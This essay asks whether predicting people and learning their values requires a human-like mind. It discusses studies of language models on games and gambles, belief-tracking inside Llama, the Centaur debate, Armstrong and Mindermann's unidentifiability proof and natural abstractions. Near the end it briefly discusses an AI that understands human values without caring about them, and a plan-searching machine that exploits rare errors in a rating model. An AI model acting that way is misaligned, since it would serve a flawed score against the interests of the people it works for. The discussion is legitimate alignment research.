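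Manning and Horton tested this idea on a game in which each player asks for between 11 and 20 units of money and receives that amount, plus a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the opponent. A player who doesn't think strategically asks for 20. One who expects the opponent to ask for 20 asks for 19, one who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on. The researchers prompted copies of GPT-4o with descriptions of different depths of reasoning, then chose the mixture of copies that best matched a set of fewer than 200 human choices.

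Manning and Horton also tried telling copies of the model to be historical figures, to have particular Myers-Briggs personality types, or to pick certain numbers. These instructions sometimes reproduced the human choices in one version of the game but failed to carry over to other versions. In four new games with smaller ranges of numbers, the mixture based on strategic reasoning had errors 53 to 73 percent lower than those of uninstructed GPT-4o.

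For their next, much larger test, Manning and Horton defined 883,320 new games by varying the numbers players could choose, the bonus and how the money was divided. Some games rewarded cooperation, while in others one player's gain was the other's loss. They drew 1,500 games at random and had 4,500 people play one each. In the average game, without further adjustment, the mixture gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as uninstructed GPT-4o did, 1.38 times as much as the standard prediction for perfectly rational players did, and 1.48 times as much as an established psychological model of strategic reasoning did.

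Because the games were a random sample, the result applies to all 883,320. This is good evidence that a predictor can predict behavior under new rules and incentives when a theory covers them. But the games are all short, involve small sums and are variants of the same original game, and the predictions are about how people play them the first time. The result doesn't show whether a predictor could anticipate how people would behave after years under a new institution. Manning and Horton point out that no statistical method can guarantee good predictions in arbitrary new settings without a correct model of the causes.

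Across these studies, explicit theory most clearly improved predictions when the data covered only a small part of what the predictor later faced. Varied data can provide some of the same benefit, as it did for the random forest. The evidence for human-like structure is harder to interpret, because nobody compared predictors that differed only in how closely they resembled a human mind. BEAST and the strategic instructions describe human ways of thinking, but expected utility also transferred well, and hardly anyone thinks people value lotteries by using its formula, which raises prizes to the power of 0.58.

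### Judgments that nobody will ever make

Sometimes people want to know what someone would think under ideal conditions. The philosopher Peter Railton suggested in 1986 that what is good for a person is, roughly, what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want them to want. Frank might similarly wonder whether he would still think it was fine to stop inviting his brother to the café if he knew exactly how his brother felt and had thought about it for a hundred years.

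No experiment can settle this. Nobody can tell Frank everything relevant, and he won't live long enough to finish thinking. Asking him what he expects to conclude only produces another judgment by the present, poorly informed Frank. Researchers could give people more facts and a few hours to think, and check whether a model predicts how their judgments change. But predictors that agree about a few hours can disagree completely about a lifetime. Imagine that 40 percent of people approve of an act at first, 50 percent after an hour of reflection, and 55 percent after two. At least two simple formulas fit, where t is the number of hours:

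| Hours of reflection | 60 − 20/2^t | 100 − 60/(1 + t)^0.263 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 55% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 90% |

Data from 1,000 hours would distinguish these two formulas, but other formulas would also fit that data and give different predictions for 100,000 hours. A good model of what changes people's minds would be safer than either formula. Its predictions would still depend on the same causes continuing to work in the same way, and a century of reflection might change how Frank weighs reasons.

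A similar mind has trouble here too. Frank's friend can't feed complete information into her decision system, because she doesn't have it, and she can't do a hundred years of thinking in an afternoon. Even if she reflected for 1,000 hours, she would learn her own conclusion, which might not be Frank's. Philosophers who have spent their lives on the same moral questions still disagree, which suggests that similar minds don't always reach the same conclusions. Frank's own answer might even depend on the order in which he learned the facts, in which case there would be no single judgment to predict unless that order was specified.

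A predictor could make its forecast easier to check by breaking it into steps. It could tell Frank which fact or argument it expects to change his mind next, and he could see whether it does. This would quickly expose a predictor that was badly wrong about him. It would give little assurance about the end of a long chain, though, because small errors add up. If each step had a 99 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that the first hundred were all right would be about 37 percent.

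## Whether language models predict people by working as people do

How far to trust a predictor in conditions that people can't test depends partly on how it gets its answers in conditions they can. It is hard to establish how a language model gets its answers. The model has no human brain or body, but it learned from text that people wrote and may have picked up some of their ways of thinking along with the facts, so it isn't a clear example of an outside model.

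Suppose a model correctly predicts that Frank will choose $3 for certain over a 10 percent chance of $32. It could have reached that prediction in at least three ways.

| Explanation | How the model gets its answer | What researchers should find if this is right |
|---|---|---|
| It learned a theory of people | It applies what it has learned about how people treat risk | Separate internal records of what is true and what each person believes; predictions that don't change when only the model's own preferences do |
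| It acquired human-like processes | It chooses as if it faced the gamble itself, and attributes the choice to Frank | Predictions that lean toward the model's own choices; errors and limits like people's |
| It matches surface patterns | It continues the text as similar passages continued | Predictions that survive the loss of important information, and that fail when a small change in wording changes the meaning |

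A model might use different methods for different questions. Matching surface patterns is most plausible where a test rewards it. For example, "all of the above" is often the correct answer in multiple-choice reading tests, and Liu and Ding note that models trained on such tests learn to favor it even when it is wrong. Surface matching also fits GPT-4o-mini's failure to respond to the changes when Schröder and colleagues reworded their moral scenarios. It fits less well with Oh and Gobet's finding that predictions failed once the text no longer showed what people had seen and won.

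*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says it is unclear whether either theory or simulation describes what language models do. It says simulation is hard to imagine in a system with no body or emotional life, but notes that models often write as a character, which looks something like simulation. Requiring a body seems too strong, because Heal's co-cognition involves only thinking about the same things as the other person, and a model might do that without feeling anything.

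### Beliefs inside a model

A language model passes text through a series of layers, each building on the results of the one before. Researchers can record the activity at any layer while the model processes one story, copy it into the same place while it processes another, and see how the model's answer changes.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, did this with Llama-3-70B. In one story, Bob fills a container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. When asked what Carla believes is in her container, the model answers "coffee." In a second story, Carla goes first and pours tea, so the answer is "tea." The researchers copied activity from the end of the second story's prompt into the first:

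| Layers copied | Model's answer about the first story |
|---|---|
| None | Coffee |
| 34 to 52 | Beer |
| After 56 | Tea |

Copying the late layers carries over the second story's answer, as expected. Copying the middle layers produces "beer", which isn't the right answer to either question. Prakash and colleagues explain that the middle layers contain a pointer to the drink that appeared first, but not yet its name. The first drink was Carla's tea in the second story and Bob's beer in the first. The effect was consistent across 80 pairs of stories. When a story states that Carla can see Bob, the model takes a further step to include what Bob did when it answers about her beliefs.

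The team found similar mechanisms in two other models and in stories from a different collection. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) had already shown that a simple statistical method could identify different characters' beliefs from a model's internal activity, and that altering this activity changed how well the model answered questions about the characters.

This is good evidence against surface matching, at least for these stories. But the stories are very simple, and the researchers studied only those the model answered correctly. In the main set, a character either knows what is in a container or doesn't, so nobody holds a false belief like Sally's about her marble.

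It's less clear whether the mechanism counts as theory or simulation. Keeping a record of who poured what looks like something a theory of people would need. But models use similar pointers to track objects in stories that don't involve beliefs. If the same mechanism tracks both beliefs and objects, that is a little like Heal's view that thinking about Frank's thought that it will rain extends the ability to think about rain.

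Researchers can also push a model toward simulation. *Think Twice* (2023) describes a method in which the model first identifies the events a character knows about, then answers from that character's position. This improved its answers about characters' mental states. However, removing events the character doesn't know about would also help a model that used a theory, so the improvement doesn't show how models work without this method.

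### Comparing models with brains

If a model worked as people do, its internal activity might resemble activity in their brains. Binz and colleagues tested this with Centaur, which they had trained on people's choices but never on brain recordings. They used brain scans of 94 people who each made 300 choices in a treasure-hunting game. The player first picks one of two vehicles, which usually go to different places, though each sometimes goes to the other's destination. On arrival, the player picks one of two characters, who may hand over treasure.

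For each person and brain region, the researchers fitted a formula that predicted brain activity from Centaur's internal activity. They fitted it to two blocks of scans and tested it on a third. Centaur did better than Llama, the model it was built from, at every layer, and much better than a conventional psychological model. In a second test, five people each read 1,000 short sentences, and Centaur's advantage over Llama was tiny, about 0.007 in correlation.

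In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) doubt that this shows much about how Centaur works. The original researchers had to fit a separate formula for each person and brain region, and each formula could use whatever parts of Centaur's activity happened to help. Orr and colleagues think the results mainly reflect the task, which both Centaur and the brain have to keep track of.

Their objection seems right. Suppose a scanner showed that part of Frank's brain is more active on evenings when he owes someone a beer. The position of his neighbor's pebble would then predict that activity, but nobody would conclude that the pebble works like a brain. A better test would compare two models that predicted people's choices equally well by different methods. Centaur and Llama don't meet that condition, because Centaur also predicts the choices better.

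Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tried to show how easily a model can match brain data. They had general-purpose language models play the treasure game and write out predicted activity for 14 brain regions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions had an average correlation of 0.93 with measured activity, compared with a peak of about 0.37 for Centaur.

The two figures measure different things, as Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge. Theirs measures whether a model can predict which regions are more active than others. The instructions included an example of a typical pattern, so a model could score well by repeating it every time. Centaur's figure measures how well it predicts changes within a region from one moment to the next, which is harder. The experiment is a good reason to be cautious about high correlations, but it doesn't show that Centaur's result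 was easy to get.

### Predicting people as too rational

A model's mistakes can also provide clues to its method. The gamble Frank turned down pays slightly more than $3 on average, so a model that predicts people will maximize their average winnings would have got his choice wrong.

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2025) compared answers from models including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Claude 3 Opus with a large set of human choices between gambles. The models' answers were closer to maximizing average winnings than people's real choices were, whether the researchers asked the models to predict people's choices or to choose as people would.

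People make a similar mistake about one another. When Liu and colleagues asked what someone's choices revealed about their preferences, the models' answers correlated highly with people's. This fits the view that the models learned a theory from human text, including the part that is wrong. If they had acquired the processes people use to choose between gambles, their choices should have been more like people's.

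Newer models still seem to overestimate how rational people are in at least some situations. Given interviews and survey answers, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted that Park and colleagues' participants would act more like rational earners than they did. Priyadarshini's *AI models like ChatGPT and Claude overestimate how smart humans really are* reports a similar finding for situations where people have to anticipate one another's choices. Neither result shows whether the error has shrunk since 2024, because the tasks were different.

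Models' own choices are also often more rational than people's:

- *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models follow expected utility theory more consistently when they reason in writing before they answer.
- *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) collects studies of strategic games. In one, GPT-3.5 bargained much as people do, while GPT-4 was "hyper-rational."
- Bini and colleagues (2026) found a split. As models became larger or more advanced, their answers became more human-like on questions about preferences, but on questions about beliefs the advanced ones often gave rational answers.

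*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) argues that models picked up human rules of thumb along with language. Describing the same choice as a gain or a loss changed the models' answers, as it changes people's, and the effect was much stronger in some kinds of story than in others. A model may instead choose as people do because it has memorized the textbook rule, but it would then presumably apply the rule in every kind of story.

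But *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) offers another possible source. The researchers trained a small network only on calculations such as 0.5 × 100 = 50, then found that its internal activity helped predict people's choices between gambles. Because the network was trained on no human writing, it is a much cleaner outside model than GPT-4 or Centaur, though only for a narrow set of choices.

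### Do a model's own choices affect its predictions?

If a model predicts people by simulation, its own preferences should affect its predictions, as they do when people assume that others share their tastes. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) measured this effect in people who made a series of choices, then predicted what an AI system would choose. In simplified form, the measure is ρ in this equation:

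predicted choice = constant + ρ × own choice + error

Suppose one person gives away 2 tokens and predicts that the AI will give 4, while another gives away 6 and predicts 6. The second person gives 4 more tokens and predicts 2 more, so ρ is 0.5. If people's predictions didn't depend on their own choices, ρ would be zero. In the experiment, ρ was positive even when people's own choices came from a related problem, so people weren't just repeating an answer they remembered.

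Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, tested language models for a similar pattern, the false consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others would choose as they do. Popular models showed it too, and its strength depended on the wording of the prompt.

Simulation would make a model's predictions about other people agree with its own choices, but the training text could also produce this agreement. If most people in the text prefer window seats, a model may choose a window seat and also predict that others will, even if neither answer influenced the other.

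A better test would change a model's preferences without giving it new information about people. *Sparks of Rationality* altered models' choices by adding a pattern associated with an emotion, such as fear, to their internal activity. Someone could use this method to make a model's choices more cautious, then ask it what Frank would choose. If its predictions about Frank stayed the same, it would probably be using a theory. If it now predicted more cautious choices for him too, it might be simulating him, although the added pattern could also have changed its predictions directly.

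The same researchers also induced emotions through prompts. In their example of a model's written reasoning, the model works out that it should gamble, notes that the user wants it to show fear, and therefore avoids the gamble. It seems to be applying a rule about what frightened people do rather than simulating fear. Written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to how a model reached its answer, and people can also play a role by applying such a rule.

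Binz and colleagues' paper includes a result that fits simulation better. They had Centaur play participants who had to predict either other people or an artificial agent in economic games. It was right 64 percent of the time about people but only 35 percent about the agent, which is how a simulator with a human-like mind would perform. But the human participants had shown the same pattern, and Centaur had been trained to imitate participants in experiments, so it may have reproduced their difficulty without sharing the cause.

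Newer models' improvement at predicting people is some indirect evidence against simulation. If models relied mainly on their own choices to predict people, they should get worse at it as they become more rational than people. Yet in Vivalt's test, GPT-6 Astra forecast the results of economics experiments more accurately than GPT-5.1. This evidence is suggestive at best, because nobody measured how rational the two models' own choices were on those tasks.

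### A memory for 256 digits

The clearest signs that Centaur doesn't work like a person come from tests by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues, reported in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (Science, 2025). They found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a short-term memory test, while people can usually remember about seven. They could also prompt it to react in one millisecond, far faster than any person can.

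These results are evidence against human-like processes in Centaur, but they are also bad predictions. A model can predict the limits of human memory without having those limits itself. A psychology textbook contains enough information to predict that nobody could repeat 256 digits, so Centaur either lacked an important piece of theory or didn't use it.

*Centaur: A Model without a Theory* (Bowers, Puebla and colleagues, 2025) argues that successful prediction isn't explanation, and that Centaur hadn't faced severe tests. Orr and colleagues call Centaur a step toward a model of behavior "sans cognition." They point out that a theory of memory rules out some patterns, such as memories becoming easier to recall over time, whereas Centaur could be trained to reproduce such data.

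This flexibility makes Centaur a poor theory of the human mind, but it could be an advantage for an outside model. If a system could learn to predict either people or aliens whose memories improved with age equally well, that would show that a predictor doesn't have to start out like its target.

Orr and colleagues also doubt that Centaur does the same tasks as people. In one experiment, people saw colors on a screen and had to press a button for one color but not the other. Centaur read sentences stating which color had appeared. Nobody has given people the written version, so it's unclear whether they would respond to it as they did to the colors, let alone use the same mental processes.

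Da Pelo and colleagues call it the "ascription fallacy" to infer from matching behavior that a machine has the mechanisms behind the human version. They judged Centaur against four things that people are thought to do in the treasure game:

| What people do | Does Centaur do it, in Da Pelo and colleagues' judgment? |
|---|---|
| Adjust their expectations a little after each result | No |
| Work out which vehicle usually leads to the better place | No |
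| Remember their first choice until they see the result | Yes |
| Have room for only a few items in memory | No |

The last "no" is hard to dispute. The first two rest largely on Centaur's design. Its connection strengths don't change during a game, and it has no component built for planning. But a network can adapt during a game or plan through changes in its activity. Llama has a mechanism for keeping track of Bob and Carla that nobody designed, and researchers found it only by looking inside the network. Centaur's simulated players also varied as real ones do. Some repeated whatever had just been rewarded, some planned ahead, and some did both. This makes it worth checking whether Centaur plans, though it doesn't establish that it does.

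Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to show that Centaur's accuracy in the game isn't special. Llama 4 Maverick, which had no training on the psychology experiments, gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 58 percent, close to Centaur's 60 percent. However, its reference file included which choices would pay off in the current round, information no human player had. When the researchers removed it, the figure fell to 51 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. The experiment therefore gives little support to their argument about mechanisms, though that argument doesn't depend on it.

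They have a stronger objection to another result. Binz and colleagues found that people took longer over choices when Centaur's predictions were less certain. A formula based on Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87 percent of the variation in response times, compared with 75 percent for one based on Llama's. But people usually take longer over close decisions, so any model that could identify those decisions would predict response times well, whatever its method.

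Binz and colleagues distinguish a model that predicts behavior from a theory that explains it. They describe turning Centaur into a theory as the next step, and they give an example of how it might help. In one experiment, people chose between two products using ratings from four experts. The researchers used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a rule for these choices: people choose the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but this rule didn't. They found that people sometimes sided with a more reliable expert even when the other product had more positive ratings. A revised rule that weighed both considerations was easy to read and predicted choices as well as Centaur did. Finding this rule required Centaur to predict choices accurately, but not to think as the participants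 did.

### Which kind of likeness?

Shared functional states have the best evidence of the three senses of "human-like." Llama has internal states that change with what a character knows and affect its answers accordingly, so they partly function as a record of that character's beliefs. The brain comparisons are weaker evidence because they show only that Centaur and people keep track of some of the same facts about a game.

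The evidence on shared processes is mixed but mostly negative. Centaur's digit memory and many models' unusually rational choices suggest processes unlike ours, while the false consensus effect and human-like reactions to wording are consistent with some shared processes. None of these studies tests whether a model feels anything. A model that avoids a gamble because a user asked it to act afraid behaves as a frightened person would, whether or not it feels fear.

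## Whether learning human values requires human-like cognition

A helpful machine would have to do more than predict people. Suppose a machine is helping Frank, who sets out for dinner with his brother, passes the Central Café on the way and stops for a beer. The machine has to predict that he will stop, work out whether stopping expressed what he values or was a lapse, and then aim to serve those values. Researchers call the task of getting a machine to find out what people value *value learning*. Someone who claims that it requires human-like cognition might have any of these steps in mind, and an argument that works for one step often fails for the others.

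### Predicting what people care about

Yudkowsky, who worried about AIs creating people in order to predict them, put forward his own version of simulation theory in a 2009 essay. On his account, putting oneself in someone's place also brings sympathy for them. It's tempting to turn the theory into an argument:

1. Human brains are too complicated to predict by theory.
2. People can predict what others value because they use their own brains as models.
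3. A machine with a different kind of mind has no such model.
4. So it can't predict what people value.

Yudkowsky doesn't accept the conclusion. He expects a powerful enough AI to predict people very well, and thinks the danger is that it would know them well but have no sympathy for them. The first premise also looks doubtful now that language models predict much of what people choose and approve of, although they may have picked up some human ways of thinking from human text.

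He is better known for arguing that human values are complex. In one of his stories, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its center, and a machine that grants wishes literally throws her out. The wisher also wanted her alive and unburned, and could go on adding conditions for a long time. A passage that Barnett (2023) quotes in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* says that a finite message could describe all the judgments a person would make, but that it wouldn't be a short one. The argument has three premises:

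1. People value many different things, and no short formula captures them all.
2. A machine that pursues some of them very hard will sacrifice the rest.
3. A mind unlike ours won't fill in the missing ones by itself.

If all three are true, a machine needs detailed information about what people value. It follows that the machine needs human-like cognition only if we also assume that nothing but a human-like mind could learn something so complicated. A comparison from Yudkowsky's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) counts against this assumption, since machines learn to recognize cats in photographs from examples, without a written rule. The complexity of human values is a good reason not to write them out by hand, but a much weaker reason to think that an outside model couldn't learn them.

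### One choice, four explanations

Predicting a person's choices is easier than working out which of them express the person's values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no amount of observed behavior is enough on its own to identify those choices.

They divide a person into two parts. A reward function, R, gives a score to every action in every situation. A planner, p, turns those scores into behavior, and contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases. The person's policy, π, is what they would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit the person if:

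p(R) = π

Inverse planning infers R by assuming something about p, usually that people are noisily rational. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer could learn without such an assumption. To make the task as easy as possible, they supposed that the observer knows π in full and so can predict the person perfectly.

Take the moment when Frank reaches the café door and goes in. At least four explanations fit:

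| Explanation | Reward for beer | Reward for dinner | Frank's planner | How to help him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He is rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher reward | Buy him a beer |
| He is perfectly anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower reward | Keep him out of the café |
| He has no preferences | 0 | 0 | Goes in whatever the rewards are | Nothing helps or harms him |
| He is tempted | 6 | 10 | Shrinks rewards that are further off | Get him past the café |

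The last row uses the values from the earlier example of temptation.

More observation doesn't rule out any of the first three explanations. Suppose Frank starts taking a longer road to his brother's house that avoids the café. His friends would see this as a sign that he knows his weakness, but a rational Frank might enjoy the longer road, an anti-rational Frank might hate it, and a Frank without preferences would just be walking. Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the rewards and produces that policy anyway.

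*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two scientific theories make identical predictions in every case, it makes no practical difference which one we use to predict. The choice between two accounts of Frank's values does make a difference, because the machine will act on it. Suppose it has to steer him to either the café or the dinner, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to him. If it chooses the café when the café is worth −1 and the dinner 1, Frank loses 2, the most he could lose. If it tosses a coin, he can still lose 1 on average. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved more generally in 2017 that whatever a machine does, there is some reward function for which it loses at least half of the maximum.

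### Why the simplest explanation doesn't have to be right

Scientists often choose the simplest of the theories that fit the same data, a principle called Occam's razor. An anti-rational Frank sounds contrived, so the principle might seem to rule him out.

Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of an explanation, K, as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose (p, R) is the explanation that people would find reasonable. Applying p to R gives Frank's policy and takes only a short extra instruction, of length a:

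K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a

Another short instruction, of length b, is enough to turn the policy into any of the first three explanations in the table. For example, a program can give 1 to whatever Frank does and 0 to everything else, and add a planner that picks the higher number. So:

K(strange explanation) ≤ K(π) + b ≤ K(p, R) + a + b

The reasonable explanation, "he values dinner more but is impatient," sums up a lot of behavior in a few words, but that isn't enough to favor it, because the strange explanations can use the same summary. A program can work out what an impatient man with those values would do, then label exactly that as what Frank wants.

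Another explanation predicts exactly the same behavior as the reasonable one. In it, the beer is worth −6 instead of 6 and the dinner is worth −10 instead of 10, but Frank's planner reverses the sign of every reward before using it. The two explanations are about the same length, so we can't reliably use simplicity to tell what Frank wants from its opposite.

The proof shows that the strange explanations are nearly as short as the shortest one possible, but not that they are shorter than the reasonable one. Small differences in length could matter, since in a standard version of Occam's razor each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. But these differences depend on the programming language and might favor the wrong answer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without proving it, that the reasonable explanation is longer because it must include the size of each human bias. In one experiment,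 the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account of people's values would have to include how much of each price was a mistake.

Evolution doesn't rule out anti-rational people, who always choose the option they want least, because an anti-rational animal that loves being burned would pull its paw out of the fire as fast as a rational one that hates it. To exclude the anti-rational animal, an observer has to assume that animals mostly want things that are good for them. That assumption is sensible, but the animal's behavior doesn't establish it. Nor can the observer assume that people want whatever increases their reproductive success, because contraception would then count as a mistake.

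### Looking inside

A brain scan could provide evidence that is missing from behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house, and only one of Bob's 990 possible hands would beat hers, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls, which ends the hand.

If Alice wants money, she probably called because she worked out the odds and expected to win. If she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, she probably called because she trusted his confidence and expected him to have the one hand that beats hers. She is rational in both accounts, but her goals are opposite. An observer who could read the program in her head might see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behavior, and whether she called because those chances were good or because they were bad.

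This works only if the observer knows what the parts of the program represent. The quantities in Alice's brain don't have labels like "chance of winning," which a programmer might give a variable. The observer could look for activity that rises when she gets good cards, but would then have to decide whether it represents hope or dread. So a perfect scan narrows the possibilities, but the observer still needs assumptions. The same is true of a particle-by-particle emulation of Frank, which would reproduce his choices and brain activity without identifying which choices were mistakes.

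### The assumptions people share

Frank's friends can easily see that he gave in to temptation, and they mostly agree about such things. Because their proof applies to people as much as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about minds that didn't come from observation alone. The two call these *normative assumptions*. One might be that a person's calm regret the next morning shows what he really wanted.

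Simulation could explain why people share these assumptions. A friend who has stopped for a beer on the way to dinner, and regretted it, will recognize the same thing in Frank. Innate knowledge of psychology could explain it too. Either way, the machine needs the assumptions. Its builders could try to supply them without giving it a human brain, but this is difficult because people can't list them.

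Armstrong has also argued that an outsider might be unable to learn human values. He imagines an alien whose species is sincere when speaking in public under strong emotion, and who assumes that people are the same. Suppose Frank stands on a chair in the café on Saturday night and shouts that there's nowhere he would rather be, then on Sunday quietly tells a friend that he wishes he had gone to his brother's. The alien would believe what Frank shouted over what he told his friend.

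She can find plenty of support for her theory. People praise powerful figures in public, mock them in private, and usually obey them, so the praise seems to fit their behavior better than the mockery does. If someone calmly explains her mistake, he is speaking in the way she considers insincere. If he tries again in public and in tears, he does so because he calmly decided to, and the performance looks false. She may then conclude, correctly, that staged emotion is insincere, which makes her even harder to correct.

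The alien's predictions could be excellent throughout, so the story isn't evidence that outsiders can't predict people. Armstrong distinguishes the strong claim that she could never learn the human theory of mind from the weaker claim that she couldn't learn it in a reasonable time. He is unsure how many assumptions she would need before she could learn the rest by observation.

She fails partly because she is so certain. A more cautious alien could test whether people are more truthful in public or in private. If Frank tells the whole café that he paid for a round but privately tells his friend that he didn't, the till receipts will show which is true. She would still have to assume that people who are more truthful in private about what they paid for are also more truthful in private about what they want. But that assumption is modest, and an alien might well make it.

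The most direct way to correct a machine's mistakes about Frank is to let him say which of his choices were errors. But his verdicts are also behavior, so they help only if the machine assumes that they mean what they seem to mean. People's verdicts also change. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambling, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of the questions can also affect what people say they value. These shifts are a serious problem for building a complete account of Frank's values, but they matter much less for the beer if he regrets it every time and says so whoever asks.

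Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay suggested another source of assumptions in 2017. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human values come from drives that we share with other mammals, together with human intelligence and thousands of years of culture.
2. Neuroscientists can identify those drives by studying many species.
3. So an account of mammalian drives could provide a foundation for describing human values.

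They drew on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who identified seven basic emotional systems in mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. A machine that assumed people have drives like these would have good reason to doubt that Frank hates his brother's company and seeks it out by mistake. The list would help less with the beer, since it provides no way to weigh a drink against a dinner. A machine could use the list without being anything like a mammal, just as a vet can learn what a cow needs without having a cow's digestive system.

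### Would an outsider have the same concepts?

A machine that learns what Frank values has to represent things such as friendship, regret and his brother. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* points out that people's values involve their own high-level concepts, so a machine can't learn those values faithfully without learning the concepts. If only a human-like mind would form these concepts, a machine with a different kind of mind would struggle to learn human values from the start.

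The AI researcher John Wentworth thinks that many concepts are *natural abstractions*, which very different minds would arrive at because the world itself makes them useful. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when one thinker's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains whatever the two sets have in common by some hidden quantity, but they may use different ones. Alice can be certain that hers, Λ, is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, exactly when it meets two conditions:

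- **Mediation:** For someone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Temperature is their standard example. In a gas that has settled to an even temperature, the molecules in either of two well-separated parts are enough to determine the temperature, and the details of the two parts are otherwise unrelated. Whatever Bob uses to explain why the parts are alike has to contain the temperature, because that is all they share. The guarantee fails without redundancy. If Alice couldn't work out Λ from X₁, Bob could use X₁ itself as his hidden quantity, and it wouldn't determine Λ. The result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

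Frank's taste for beer might come close to meeting these conditions. An observer could discover it from either his winter evenings or his summer evenings alone, and it may be most of what those evenings have in common. If his wish to make peace with his brother affected only one evening of his life, it would fail the redundancy test, so an alien might not have a concept for it.

Even a guaranteed translation doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. It ensures that Bob has the information in Alice's concept, but he may use it differently. He could keep a perfect record of what Alice calls Frank's taste for beer, but treat it as the strength of an aversion that Frank's backward planner makes him act against. Somebody still has to tell Bob whether Frank likes or dislikes beer.

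Some evidence suggests that different learners converge on similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every possible meaning. They also note that different neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations. Researchers have found many human concepts inside AI systems, though they may be more likely to notice and report the ones they recognize.

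In an earlier online discussion, Wentworth put the chance that the things people care about are natural abstractions at 85 percent or more. He was less sure about human values, because they differ so much between cultures. Yudkowsky said in 2024 that he would expect an AI's concept of electrons to be much like ours, but would not expect this of concepts that depend on the thinker's own makeup. For example, a mind that never experiences effort might have no concept of something being "easy to understand." He thinks human values depend on our makeup in the same way.

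Wentworth replied about a year and a half later, agreeing that an AI wouldn't apply "easy to understand" to itself as people do. But he thought it might well need the concept to predict people. That seems right. A predictor could track how hard people find things without finding anything hard itself.

### What language models' grasp of values shows

By 2023, GPT-4 could answer most everyday moral questions sensibly and usually did what people meant instead of what they literally said. Barnett argued this was evidence against part of MIRI's case for pessimism. He separated three things a machine might do: understand human values in a way people can't access, provide a usable function that rates how good any outcome is, and care about that function. MIRI's researchers had often described the second as hard. GPT-4 seemed close to doing it about as well as an ordinary person, since anyone could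 describe an outcome to it and ask whether the outcome was good.

In Barnett's paraphrase, Yudkowsky replies that the hard part is getting an AI to care about human values, and that the argument was never about getting it to understand them. On this view, GPT-4's answers are no evidence that it cares. Barnett agrees that GPT-4 may not care, but he quotes MIRI's Nate Soares, who wrote in 2016 that safely extracting people's preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task." Barnett concludes that MIRI expected trouble getting an AI both to understand human values and to care about them.

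Both sides accept that a machine can know what people value without sharing their motives, which matters more here than who is right about the history. A language model can also largely deal with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because its training text contains many remarks that someone gave in, didn't mean it or wasn't himself that night. If we ask it whether Frank's beer was a lapse, it can predict what people would say. Identifying values then becomes a problem of predicting judgments again, as long as we assume that people's judgments are a good guide to what Frank values. The people who ask the question and trust the answer have already made that assumption, so the model doesn't have to discover it.

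This solution inherits the faults of the judgments it relies on. Where people disagree about what counts as an error, their text will contain conflicting judgments, and nobody has recorded what people would think under ideal conditions. Older models such as GPT-4o-mini could also misjudge an act when its description was worded strangely.

Heavy use would expose rarer mistakes. If a model rates one plan in a million as wonderful when it is terrible, someone who asks about ten plans will almost certainly never encounter such a plan, but a machine that searches ten million plans for the best rating will find about ten and may well choose one. A human judge would also have blind spots, so a more human-like model might not be any safer. Limiting how hard the machine searches would help more.

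### Caring about what people value

The strongest recent case for human-like machinery concerns motivation. Steven Byrnes studies how to make a hypothetical "brain-like" AI safe, meaning one that learns by principles similar to the brain's. His argument, which he summarizes in Byrnes's *A new version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety" is out!*, has these premises:

1. All human desires, including those for friendship and justice, come directly or indirectly from innate drives.
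2. Learning about the world produces only beliefs about what is the case, and no desires.
3. A brain-like AI will therefore want only what its own built-in drives lead it to want.
4. Human social drives are a known example of drives that can lead to kindness.

He concludes that human social drives are a promising place to start. Raising such an AI in a loving family wouldn't be enough, because a child who responds to love already has the drives that make love matter.

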